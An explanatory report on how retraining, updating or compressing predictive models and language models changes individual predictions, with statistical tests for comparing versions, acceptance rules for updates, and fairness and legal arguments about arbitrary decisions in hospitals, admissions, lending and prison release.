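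They then used each run to pick ten molecules for each protein from a separate catalogue of 468. Two runs shared 2.2 of the ten on average. By chance they would have shared about 0.2, so the runs had learned something in common, but a laboratory testing the ten picks would still have tested mostly different molecules after retraining. Breaking ties differently within one run left 9.9 of the ten unchanged, so ties did not cause the difference between runs.

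Qiu and colleagues checked whether the different choices led to worse results, using published measurements of 70 molecules on 65 kinases, a family of proteins that many cancer drugs target. No seed had clearly more active candidates in its top five on average, although results for individual molecules and proteins varied. But the check covered only three seeds and one family of proteins, so it is weak evidence that the runs were equally useful.

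High overlap can be misleading too. Qiu and colleagues also compared 13 published systems, two of which shared an average of 3.74 of the ten proteins they picked for a molecule. When the researchers shuffled one system's lists, so that each molecule got a list meant for another, the average was 3.75. The systems agreed because both favoured certain proteins whatever the molecule was. Similarly, a shop that recommends its ten best-sellers to every customer would have perfect overlap between runs. A study of many lists should therefore include a shuffled comparison.

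In *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) ranked college applicants with models trained on different bootstrap samples. Under every admissions policy they tried, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%, so fewer than half of those places consistently went to the same people. Removing race from the data made the rankings more arbitrary for most applicants. These models differed in their training data, whereas the Stanford runs differed only in their random seed.

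### Repeated answers from one model

Once trained, a hospital's risk model normally gives the same record the same score every time. Many language models generate the words of an answer partly at random, so their rankings can change from one request to the next without any retraining.

*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how shortlists changed between runs, using 572 CVs from 11 occupations. Each model scored every CV against a job description seven times. The researchers averaged each CV's seven scores to get a reference shortlist of five for each job, then counted how many of the five were missing from each run's shortlist.

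| Model | Share of the reference shortlist missing from a single run |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% |
| JEV | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% |

With GPT-6 Luna, about one and a half of the five candidates changed. JEV and Laya return probabilities for preset answers instead of writing text, which partly explains their stability. The two GPT models also gave coarser scores, so they had more ties for fifth place. The comparison is fairly lenient because each run contributes to the average it is compared with. Two single runs would probably differ more.

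This variation can be mistaken for bias. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a detail such as gender or ethnicity to a CV, between 24.5% and 50% of the candidates GPT-6 Luna had shortlisted fell out of the top five, depending on the detail. Without the repeated runs, an auditor might have concluded that the added detail caused changes that often happen without it.

Repeated answers can also serve as a baseline for judging a change of model. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares the brands that AI systems recommend to shoppers. Asking the same model the same question again on the same day gave Jaccard indices of 0.50 to 0.61, which means that two lists of equal length shared about 67–76% of their brands. Between two providers, the index was 0.35, or about 52% of brands shared. Changing provider therefore altered the lists more than repeating the question did.

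The same comparison works for an updated language model. An employer could ask the old and new versions to rank the same candidates several times each. If two lists from the same version have an average Jaccard index of 0.55, for both the old and new versions, and one list from each version has an average of 0.50, most of the turnover would have happened without the update. Averaging several answers from one version would reduce the variation between repeated answers, but it would not remove differences caused by the update, because every answer from the new version shares them.

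## Checking a new model against the one in use

Before the hospital replaces its model, it should score its past test patients, whose outcomes it knows, with both the old model and the proposed one. Each patient then belongs in one of four groups:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | Both right | Loss |
| Old model wrong | Win | Both wrong |

Suppose the hospital has two possible updates. Each raises the number of correct predictions from 9,000 to 9,100 out of 10,000, but one changes far more predictions than the other.

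| | High-churn update | Low-churn update |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,500 | 8,950 |
| Wins | 600 | 150 |
| Losses | 500 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 400 | 850 |
| Churn | 11% | 2% |
| McNemar's z | 3.0 | 7.1 |

McNemar's test checks whether the surplus of wins is larger than luck would explain. It uses only the patients whose prediction changed. If the two models were equally accurate, each of these patients would be as likely to be a win as a loss, and the surplus would have a standard deviation of √(wins + losses). The test statistic is therefore:

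z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here z is 100/√1,100 = 3.0 for the high-churn update and 100/√200 = 7.1 for the low-churn update, so both gains are probably real. If fewer than about 25 predictions change, an exact binomial calculation is safer.

Like accuracy, the test does not detect churn that cancels out, so z is 0 when there are 500 wins and 500 losses. The test also assumes that cases are independent, so a patient with 12 monthly records should not count as 12 cases. Finally, it assumes a single planned comparison. If a team tries 20 unrelated updates that make no real difference, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement.

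The same table works for the version of the programme with 200 calls, where a "yes" means a place on the list.

### Churn that would have happened anyway

The hospital should compare an update's churn with baseline churn, which is the churn between runs of the unchanged pipeline. Suppose the high-churn update adds a new laboratory test to the model's inputs, and baseline churn is 5%, as in the earlier examples. Retraining without the new test would have produced about 5 of the update's 11 percentage points of churn, so only the other 6 can be attributed to the test. Two runs of the unchanged pipeline would differ by about 250 wins and 250 losses, so retraining alone would cause roughly half of the update's 500 losses.

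The low-churn update's 2% is below the baseline, which would be very unlikely if the hospital had retrained from scratch. It could happen if the team made a small correction to the existing model or used a training method that keeps the new model close to the old one.

If the new pipeline is more or less stable than the old one, the right yardstick is the average of their two baseline churns. For one patient, let q be the share of the old pipeline's runs that predict "yes" and q′ the share of the new pipeline's runs that do. Two old runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), two new runs with probability 2q′(1 − q′), and one of each with probability q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the first two expressions from the third leaves (q − q′)². Over all patients, then:

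expected excess churn = average of (q − q′)²

The expected excess is zero only if the change did not alter any patient's chance of a "yes". But the size of the excess does not determine how many patients were affected. An excess of 6 points could mean that 600 patients went from never getting a "yes" to always getting one, or that 2,400 patients went from a 25% chance to a 75% chance.

The baseline runs should match the update in everything except the change under study. If the hospital adds the laboratory test and a new quarter of records at the same time, it should also train the old pipeline on the newer records. Otherwise it cannot tell which of the two changes caused the excess.

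### Why needless churn hides a real improvement

For a given gain in accuracy, the number of test cases needed to detect it is proportional to churn. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a team needs roughly:

test cases ≈ 7.8 × churn / gain²

Detecting a gain of one percentage point takes about 8,600 test cases for the high-churn update and 1,600 for the low-churn one. A hospital with 2,000 test patients would probably detect the improvement from the low-churn update and miss the one from the high-churn update.

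Cormier and colleagues suggest a cheaper method for teams that have to pay people to label cases. The team runs both models on a very large number of unlabelled cases and labels only a sample of those on which the models disagree, because cases with the same prediction cannot affect the difference in accuracy. In the earlier example of a rise from 90% to 91%, the team needs to label only ten differences if churn is at its minimum of 1%. It needs to label almost 1,000 if churn is at its maximum of 19%, because only 10 in 19 differences are then wins.

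Reducing churn makes an improvement easier to confirm only if most of the changes it removes are needless. In one experiment on data about Twitter discussions, researchers trained a support vector machine to stay closer to its predecessor. Compared with ordinary retraining, this cut churn by 30% and left accuracy unchanged. The chance of confirming the improvement over the old model by labelling 100 examples on which the two models disagreed rose from 42% to 87%. For a random forest on the same data, churn fell by 14%, but the chance of confirming the improvement fell from 42% to 16% because the method removed too many of the changes that corrected errors.

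### Outcomes that arrive late or only for some cases

While the hospital waits for outcomes, it can test the update on older data. It trains both pipelines on records up to a year ago and compares them on patients scored soon afterwards, whose six-month outcomes are now known. This tests the pipelines rather than the exact models the hospital would use, and it misses any recent drift. The hospital can measure churn on its current patients straight away, and repeat the comparison when their outcomes are known.

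Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose a new model would reject 300 applicants whom the old model accepted, and accept 300 whom the old model rejected. Of the 300 who got loans, 90 defaulted and 210 repaid, so the new model would have been right to reject 90 and wrong to reject 210. Nobody knows whether the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the new model could be right about all of them, some of them or none. Overall, it could make anywhere from 180 fewer errors than the old model to 420 more. The lender could narrow that range by lending to a random sample of the rejected applicants whom the new model would accept, though some of those loans would go bad.

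The hospital's own calls can distort the comparison too. If a call prevents an admission, the old model's "yes" looks like a mistake, and a new model that predicts "no" for the same patient is counted as correct. The more admissions the calls prevent, the more the comparison will favour a model that predicts "no" for those patients. Using data from before the programme began avoids this problem, as does leaving a random group of patients uncalled, though that is harder to justify.

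### Predicting which cases will change

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether near-equivalent versions of the current model could be used to identify in advance the people an update is likely to affect. They used three datasets: Adult (who has a high income), Credit (who defaults on a credit card) and HMDA (who gets a mortgage). They trained sets of five small neural networks, each with a different random seed, and flagged everyone who got different predictions from the networks in a set.

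They then simulated a large and a small update. For the large one, they trained the old model on a random half of the data and the new model on all of it. For the small one, they trained the old model on 95% of the data instead of half, which is similar to the hospital adding three months of records to five years' worth.

| Dataset | People flagged | Changed in large update | Of those, flagged | Changed in small update | Of those, flagged |
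|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.7% | 5.8% | 58% | 2.8% | 73% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 5.0% | 47% | 2.9% | 85% |
| HMDA | 2.1% | 4.2% | 68% | 0.7% | 78% |

Flagging 5% of people at random would catch only about 5% of the changes, so the flags were informative, especially for small updates. Watson-Daniels and colleagues do not report how many flagged people went on to change, but the figures imply roughly a quarter to a half in the small updates. (The HMDA figures for the large update do not fit together. A flagged group half the size of the changed group cannot contain 68% of it, so the numbers may come from different runs.)

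They also tried a network designed to estimate its own uncertainty. It caught 81–91% of the changes in small updates, partly because its versions gave different predictions for more people, 10–14% of the total.

The experiment covers only part of what happens in a real update. The networks had a single hidden layer, and the updates only added randomly chosen records from the same dataset, with no new inputs and no drift. The hospital could use several runs to warn staff about patients whose result may change at the next routine retraining, but it should expect to miss more such patients after a major revision.

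### Losses when people rely on a model

*Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) explains why losses can matter more than their effect on accuracy suggests. People who work with a model learn which cases it usually gets right and trust it more on those. If an update introduces errors in those cases, their experience misleads them. Bansal and colleagues raised this problem in 2019, in research on people who had learned when to trust a model. Yan and colleagues studied losses in image classifiers in 2021, and Xie and colleagues did the same for language models later that year. Much of this research calls a loss a "negative flip".

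Losses are common when language models change. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models from 2023 to 2025 on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two other studies tested models compressed by quantisation to 8 or 4 bits per weight. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested models called Clef, which choose one answer from a fixed list. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested reward models, which score chatbot answers so that a computer can pick the better one. The wins for the two version updates below are calculated from the reported accuracies and losses.

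| Change | Test cases | Change in accuracy (points) | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 3,000 | −0.6 | about 260 | 277 |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 3,000 | +2.1 | about 430 | 365 |
| Clef compressed to 4 bits | 31,275 | −0.02 | 430 | 436 |
| Llama-based reward model compressed to 4 bits | 2,985 | −0.03 | 59 | 60 |

McNemar's test showed no sign of a change in the reward model's accuracy (p = 1.00), although 4% of its choices had changed. *BEFORE THE FLIP* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. Compressing that model to 4 bits changed 265 of its 9,000 answers but barely affected its accuracy.

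The losses can look small or large depending on the denominator. Llama's 277 losses are 9% of all the questions but 29% of the 951 that the old version got right. Some of those 951 were probably lucky guesses, since the old version got only about a third of the questions right. A new version would lose many of these lucky guesses even if it were just as capable.

The two denominators are easy to confuse. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive language models to grade how relevant passages of text were to search queries. They say that replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lost 28% of the old model's correct grades. The 28% must be a share of all grades, because accuracy fell by 20 to 22 points from 56 to 60%, and losing 28% of the correct grades could lower it by at most 17 points. Nearly half of the previously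 correct grades were therefore lost. Losses were lower for smaller upgrades, at 2.3% from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash.

### Which of these losses come from the change?

Yu and colleagues repeated their Gemini tests three times, and overall accuracy hardly varied. Individual grades could still have changed between runs, as they can after retraining, so some of the 2.3% could be ordinary variation between requests.

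Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, separated real changes from noise by asking each version of a model the same 2,000 questions ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Cacioli classified 15.3% of the questions as reliably better and 12.7% as reliably worse, counting a change of at least two answers in ten as reliable. This cut-off is lenient, because on a question that a model gets right half the time, two sets of ten answers from the same version would differ by that much about half the time. But the median change was nine answers in ten, so noise cannot explain the overall result.

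Cacioli also compared a single answer from each version, using Llama 3 and 3.1. This comparison flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over ten answers. It also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably. A single comparison is therefore a poor way to identify which cases an update has affected, even if it gives a fair estimate of how many.

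Blagojevich and Sunderland measured baseline churn for compression by restarting the same model with the same settings. The table shows how many of 2,400 answers changed, across two sizes of model:

| What changed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Restart with identical settings | 0–22 |
| Different software to run the model | 6–16 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21–51 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 84–139 |

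Compression to 4 bits clearly had an effect. The mildest 8-bit version changed 21 and 25 answers for the two models, and these changes probably also came from compression, because restarting the uncompressed model on the same software changed nothing. The noisiest restart changed a similar number of answers, but it involved a different compressed version running on different software. Baseline churn has to be measured on the same set-up as the update, and with more than one repeat. Three launches of one 4-bit version differed from each other by 4, 22 and 22 answers, so a team that compared only the closest pair would have underestimated the baseline by a factor of five.

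Some of these changes have little practical effect. Shewale and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Compressing the reward models changed the chosen solution for 15–66% of the problems, depending on the model and method, but it changed the final answer for only 3–10%, because many solutions reach the same answer.

Changes are also easier to predict than losses. In the smaller Clef model, the 16% of questions with the least confident answers accounted for at least 86% of the changes under every type of compression. When Sheng and Lu used the new model's confidence to predict losses, the AUC was 0.82–0.85 among multiple-choice questions that the old model had got right, but only 0.59–0.63 among all the questions. It was lower among all the questions because low confidence is also common where the new model has corrected an error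 or where both versions are wrong. A hospital that does not yet know the outcomes cannot tell which answers the old model got right, so the lower range is the relevant one.

### Rules for accepting an update

An acceptance rule sets in advance what a new model must achieve to replace the old one. One such rule caps losses. Xie and colleagues built this kind of cap into training in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), requiring losses to be zero or below a fixed share of cases. A cap of zero is unrealistic for the hospital, since retraining its unchanged pipeline causes about 250 losses. A cap of 100 would accept the low-churn update and reject the high-churn one. But it would also reject an update with 600 wins and 200 losses, a net gain of 400, and accept one that changes nothing.

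Teams can get round a cap by making many small updates. Four updates with 90 losses each would all pass, but after the fourth, up to 360 predictions that were right at the start of the year could be wrong. The hospital should therefore compare each new model with a fixed older one as well. Teams can also get round the cap by training many runs and submitting the one with the fewest losses on the test patients. Part of that run's advantage will be luck, so the final check needs patients the team did not use to choose it.

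A cap treats all losses alike, but a missed admission is worse than a needless call. The hospital's threshold of 20% implies that a missed admission is four times as bad, since it means accepting up to four needless calls for each patient who would have been admitted. Suppose the high-churn update's 600 wins are all needless calls avoided, while its 500 losses are 200 missed admissions and 300 needless calls. The weighted result is 600 − (200 × 4 + 300) = −500, so the update makes the programme worse even though it improves accuracy. The hospital must choose the weights before it sees the results, because a team that can adjust them afterwards can make almost any update pass. If the weights are very large, a handful of missed admissions, which could easily be due to chance, will decide the outcome.

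Setting limits for each subgroup helps protect patients when an overall average hides harm to their group. Qwen 3 answered more questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 overall, but Cacioli found that it got worse on more law questions than it improved on. However, a strict limit can block nearly every update. Suppose the hospital divides its patients into 20 groups of 500 and rejects any update that has more losses than wins in any group. Even if the high-churn update helped every group equally, it would have more than a 99% chance of failing, because each group has only about 55 changed predictions and some groups will have more losses than wins by chance. The low-churn update would fail about a third of the time. Rejecting an update only when there is clear statistical evidence of harm solves this, but it gives small groups little protection, and a team could hide a problem by splitting an affected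 group into smaller ones.

The hospital can also run both models for a few months, using only the old one to decide whom to call. This reveals churn on current patients and faults that stored data would not show, such as a laboratory result that arrives too late to be used. It does not show whether the new model's decisions would be better for patients. To find that out, the hospital could choose at random which model to follow for each patient on whom they disagree, since the other patients would get the same care either way.

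With the high-churn update, about 1,100 patients would take part. If a fifth of them would normally be admitted, the trial could reliably detect only a difference in admissions of about seven percentage points or more. Many worthwhile updates would have a smaller effect, so a rule that requires a statistically significant benefit would block them and leave an increasingly outdated model in use. The hospital also needs to fix the trial's length beforehand, because a team that checks the results every week can stop as soon as they look good by chance.

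## What changed predictions do to the people and decisions behind them

When the hospital retrains its model, almost every patient's score changes slightly, but most patients are unaffected. The change can affect a patient only if it moves their score across the threshold or the cutoff for the call list. With the threshold, about 500 of the 10,000 patients get a different decision. With a list of 200 calls, about 50 patients leave the list and 50 others join it.

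The effect of a changed prediction depends on the programme. A nurse who checks each record before phoning may overrule some of the changes. Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. A patient who isn't called this quarter can be called next quarter, whereas surgery can't be undone.

Retraining the model between lists also makes a patient less likely to be left off every one. Suppose half of all runs would put a patient on the list. If the hospital retrains every quarter and the runs are independent, the patient has a 6% chance of missing all four lists in a year. If it keeps one model all year and the patient's record hardly changes, the chance is 50%. Successive models share most of their training data, so the real figure with retraining would be somewhere in between. With or without retraining, the patient would be on two of the four lists on average.

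### The same benefit for different patients

Suppose a call prevents one in five of the admissions that would otherwise happen, and that the old and new lists share 150 patients.

| | Patients | Admissions without a call | Admissions prevented by a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 150 | 90 | 18 |
| Only on the old list | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Only on the new list | 50 | 25 | 5 |

Calling the patients on either list prevents 23 admissions, so a manager who looks only at the total has no reason to prefer one. But each of the 50 patients who lose their place had a 50% risk of admission that a call would have cut to 40%. Switching lists therefore leads to about five more admissions among them and about five fewer among the patients who replace them.

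In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar choice with data modelled on a real hospital's care programme. In one version, the programme had 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom 320 qualified because they would have at least two chronic illnesses the following year. They trained about 1,000 near-equivalent neural networks on bootstrap samples, and every network picked a different group of 250. On average, about 88% of the patients picked did qualify.

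However, 15–30% of the 320 qualified patients (48 to 96 people) were not on any model's list, depending on how the researchers produced the models. A typical list missed about 100 qualified patients, and at least about half of those were missed by every model. A new seed would not help these patients, because the error is stable across models.

### Do reviewers follow the score?

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether human review keeps differences between models from affecting decisions. They worked with a selective US university in its 2021–22 admissions cycle, after it had made standardised tests optional. Admissions officers saw each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, which gave the applicant's decile by predicted chance of admission. The score helped them decide which applications to read early or look at again,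 but it did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

The researchers trained one model on the previous year's applicants and another on the previous two years'. The models' AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88. For each of 19,545 applications, the officers saw a score from one of the two models, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73%.

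Among those applicants, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently produce larger effects. When the results were split into 12 groups by the size and direction of the gap, three were statistically significant, but in two of those the higher score appeared to hurt the applicant.

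Lee and colleagues conclude that the decisions were largely unaffected by which score the officers saw. The experiment rules out a large absolute effect, but it cannot exclude an increase of 1.1 percentage points, which would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter because admission was rare. Also, 45% of the disagreements were by only one point on the ten-point scale, which an officer could reasonably ignore.

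It is also unclear why the scores had so little effect. Officers may have paid them little attention, or used them but discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues treat the scores as meaningful inputs because applicants with higher scores were admitted more often. That is weak evidence, because the models were built to predict admission, and their scores would match the decisions fairly well even if no officer had looked at them.

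The result probably applies best where experienced staff have other information and are free to disagree with the model. The admissions officers, for example, had recommendation letters, which the models did not use. Earlier studies that Lee and colleagues review had mixed results. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, although they made allowances for young defendants. An experiment with a different risk score, used before trial, found little overall effect on judges' decisions. If the hospital's nurses phone whoever is on the list, nobody reviews the changes before they take effect, so the admissions result is no reason for reassurance.

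### Near-equivalent models for prison releases

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate an inmate's risk of reoffending. Staff use its risk levels in evaluations that judges consider when deciding on parole. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, examines how much the choice of model could matter in this setting. Their data cover 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, with 43 facts about each person. The outcome to be predicted was whether the person returned to prison to serve a sentence for a new crime committed within five years.

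Singh and Castillo looked for simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points and predict reoffending if the total is high enough. They ran a search program from ten random starting points to find accurate systems. For each one, they then searched systems with an error rate at most one percentage point higher for those with the smallest differences in error between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They kept the best of these, which gave them 78 systems.

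They tested the systems on 1,881 people released in 2019. On average, two systems gave the same result for 91% of people, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70%. Most of the differences were for people close to the cutoff. The results matched this often even though the systems weighted the same facts quite differently.

In theory, agreement could have been much lower. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit that depends only on the number of models and their average error rate. The accurate systems from the first search were wrong for 35% of the 2019 group. For 78 systems with that error rate, the formula gives a minimum average agreement of about 54%. Agreement would be that low only if the mistakes were spread as evenly as possible, with about 27 of the 78 systems wrong about each person. In practice, the systems were mostly wrong about the same people, which is why Singh and Castillo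 think worst-case analysis overstates the problem. They suggest their extra requirements may also have raised agreement, since every system had to keep differences between groups small and could never raise a person's score for making progress in rehabilitation.

The remaining disagreement is substantial. An average of 9% is about 170 of the 1,881 people, and for more than 560 people, at least one system disagreed with the others. All 78 systems came from the same training data, so the study does not show how much retraining on newer releases would change predictions. The average is the better guide to how many decisions a change of model would affect. A prisoner who asks whether any equally good model would have given a lower risk is asking about the worst case. The 78 systems cannot settle that, because the search was not exhaustive and a system it missed might disagree more.

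### Is the person wronged?

The 50 patients who lose their calls are worse off, but the hospital has not necessarily wronged them. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, describe an argument by the legal scholar Pauline Kim that nobody is entitled to have one model chosen over an equally accurate one. Kim was defending employers who switch to a model that disadvantages fewer people from a protected group. By this argument, an applicant whom the old model would have picked was never entitled to the job.

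Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman (2022) also argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself. A lender that uses a poor rule to choose its customers mainly harms its own business, and it has no duty to rejected applicants to pursue profit efficiently. If it broke a promise to them or discriminated by race, it would wrong them for that reason, not because its rule was arbitrary. On this view, the hospital can use either list, because both serve its purpose equally well.

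Black and colleagues disagree. They argue that developers can no longer justify a model by saying it was the most accurate one available if an equally accurate model would have approved an applicant it turned down, because accuracy doesn't explain why the lender used one model and not the other. They therefore want developers to state and justify further criteria, such as similar error rates across groups, and to document how they chose among the models that met them. They also distinguish a random choice, which someone makes deliberately and for a reason, from an arbitrary one, which people may make without noticing.

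Every cutoff produces near misses, and few people would say that the hospital wrongs the patient ranked 201st by not calling. The hospital can point to something about the patient if the ranking reflects a real difference in risk, but it has no medical reason to give if only the random seed separates two patients.

A stricter rule would require the reason for each serious decision to hold again when training is rerun. Taken literally, this is too strict for a list with a fixed length. If 90% of runs select a patient, one rerun in ten still leaves that patient off the list of people to phone, and some patients near the cutoff will always be less certain than that. Requiring a good reason for the procedure is more realistic, and is close to what Black and colleagues propose. Kim's argument does not rule this out, because a patient may have no right to a particular model and still be entitled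 to an explanation of how the hospital chose it.

Jain and colleagues, who include Creel, take a position between the two sides. They argue that a near-equivalent model is not arbitrary, because it serves the decision-maker's purpose, but that using only one may still be unfair. People can have claims to a good based on need, merit or a promise, they say, and when there is not enough for everyone, people with equal claims should have equal chances. The 50 patients who lose a call and the 50 who gain one have the same risk, so on this view they have equal claims, and a model that always favours the same 50 treats the others unfairly. This argument is more relevant to how the hospital should share out calls than to whether it may retrain.

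Medicine may also be a special case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that Creel and Hellman allow exceptions where another right makes arbitrariness matter, and asks whether patients have a right to consistent treatment. It also argues that patients cannot meaningfully consent to a decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally good models. The consent argument seems more persuasive for a treatment decision than for a phone call the patient can decline.

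The law gives each side some support. Black and colleagues explain that US lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but generally have to justify how they make decisions only if the process has a disproportionate effect on a protected group. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that because equally good models nearly always exist, companies in housing, employment and credit should have a stronger legal duty to look for one that discriminates less.

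Such a search may not remove the disparity. In Jain and colleagues' simulation, the Black patients a model selected were typically sicker than the white patients it selected, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. Even under the fairest near-equivalent model, the selected Black patients had 12–19% more chronic illnesses than the selected white patients, depending on how the researchers produced the models. Other selections would have removed the gap without lowering the share of qualified patients, but the researchers could find them only because they already knew who would become ill.

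### When many institutions use one model

Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned with scale. A person turned down by one lender for an arbitrary reason can try another, but if every lender uses the same model, the same reason shuts the person out everywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification that an arbitrary rule cannot provide.

Suppose 40% of near-equivalent models would accept a certain applicant, who applies to six lenders. If each lender trains its own model and the results are independent, the chance that all six refuse is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If they share one model, the chance is 60%. The expected number of offers is 2.4 in both cases, but with a shared model the applicant gets either six offers or none.

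Disagreement between models can therefore protect people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) suggests that some arbitrariness may be acceptable, or even necessary, in hiring because candidates usually apply to several employers. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) says that standardising on one model can also worsen outcomes for the organisations that use it.

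Black and colleagues recognise the same benefit but also give an example in which disagreement looks like a fault. In a study of 500,000 credit files, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three US credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary. However, differences in the bureaus' data could explain some of the gap, and a consumer with one unusually low score is still better off than one with three.

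Separate models may protect people less than the 5% figure suggests, because lenders can buy the same product or train on similar data. In Jain and colleagues' simulation, any two near-equivalent models gave the same outcome to about 95–99% of patients, and some qualified patients were never selected. Patients have fewer alternatives than job applicants. If only one hospital in the area runs a calling programme, its model alone can exclude a patient, so Creel and Hellman's concern could apply to a single institution.

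### Giving reasons and hearing appeals

A correct explanation of one model's score may not explain the decision well. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that made identical predictions, although one relied on gender and the other on income and tax payments. The hospital could truthfully tell a patient that two recent emergency visits were not enough to get onto the list. If half of its runs would have selected that patient, the choice of run mattered just as much, and an explanation that omits it makes the decision sound more certain than it was.

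Retraining can also invalidate advice about how to get a better result. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) warns that an update is most likely to waste the efforts of people whose predictions vary most between models. Suppose a lender rejects applicants with a predicted default risk of 20% or more and tells one of them how to get below that level. The applicant follows the advice, and their predicted risk now averages 19% across retrained models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. About 39% of those models would still reject the application. To be 95% sure of acceptance after the next retraining, the applicant would need an average of about 14%. A lender that gives such advice should either build such a margin into the target or promise to honour the old target for a fixed period.

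The same thing can happen to prisoners. Singh and Castillo's scoring systems never raise a person's score for making progress, but that guarantee holds only within one system. If an updated model gives less weight to education, for example, a prisoner who has completed a course may not get a better score at the next assessment.

An appeal should correct errors in the patient's record or consider facts the model did not have, rather than run the training again. If appeals reran the training, a patient whom half of the runs select would have an 88% chance of success within three attempts, and one whom only 10% select would have a 27% chance, so the calls would go to whoever appealed most often. The hospital also has to keep the old model so that it can check how that model produced the score. If there are only 200 calls, each successful appeal takes one from another patient unless the hospital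 reserves a few for appeals.

Even after a successful review, people may still use the original score. Singh and Castillo mention reports from Catalonia that prosecutors cited high RisCanvi scores to oppose release, although evaluation teams had already lowered the risk level and explained why.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any of the 78 systems assigns, so that prisoners don't need to appeal. They call this a "built-in appeal" and argue that doubt should favour the individual when the consequence is a punishment. Compared with the accurate systems from the first search, the rule wrongly labelled about 200 fewer people in the 2019 group as likely to reoffend, but missed about 75 more who did. It was also more accurate overall, at 71% compared with 65%. Part of that gain probably comes from the training data, in which about 55% of people had reoffended,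 compared with 29% of the 2019 group. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate the group's risk, so almost any rule that lowered the scores would have improved accuracy. The hospital could not apply a similar rule by phoning everyone whom any run selects, because it can make only 200 calls.

### Measuring whether the programme works

Changes to the list also make it harder to tell whether the calls work. Suppose the hospital retrains every quarter, and each new list of 200 replaces 50 patients with people who have not been on it before. By the end of the year, 350 patients will have received calls, for an average of 2.3 quarters each. With a fixed list, 200 patients would have received calls for all four quarters. If patients need six months of coaching to benefit, as many as 150 of the 350 could have left the list too early, and the average benefit per patient would fall even though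 the coaching was just as good.

It is better to count all patients from their first call, including those who later drop off the list, and to report how long they received calls. Counting only those who stayed all year would not solve the problem, because they tend to have the highest scores, and calls may help them more or less than others. The hospital should also record which model selected each patient. Otherwise, if results change after retraining, nobody could tell whether the cause was the coaching or the new mix of patients.

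Disagreement between runs can help with this problem too. Suppose the hospital saved 100 runs and picked one at random to produce its list. Among patients whom about half of the runs select, chance decided who got a call, so the patients who were called and those who weren't should have similar health on average. Comparing the two groups' admissions gives a fair estimate of the effect of a call. The comparison would be unfair if nurses had swapped patients on and off the list, or if the team had picked the run because it liked the names on it.

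A planned experiment would be more reliable. Lee and colleagues used the disagreement between two equally good models to vary the score that officers saw, without giving any applicant a score from a model known to be worse. The hospital could do something similar with two lists of 200 that share 150 patients. It would pair each of the 50 patients only on the first list with one only on the second, and toss a coin to decide which one gets the call, so the nurses would still make 200 calls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in admissions from 50% to 40%, the hospital would need about 385 patients in each group, or about eight quarterly lists with new patients each time. The result would apply only to patients near the cutoff, and the effect on the 150 patients on both lists could be quite different.

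## Training models that change less

Two models can disagree about a patient because of randomness in training, because they learned from different records, or because someone changed the pipeline. No single method deals with all three causes, so the right method depends on what will change at the next retraining.

| Method | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| Averaging over seeds | The effect of chance in training |
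| Bagging, paired training | The effect of chance and of which available records each model learned from |
| Distillation, stabilisation, combining old and new models | The difference between a new model and the one in use |
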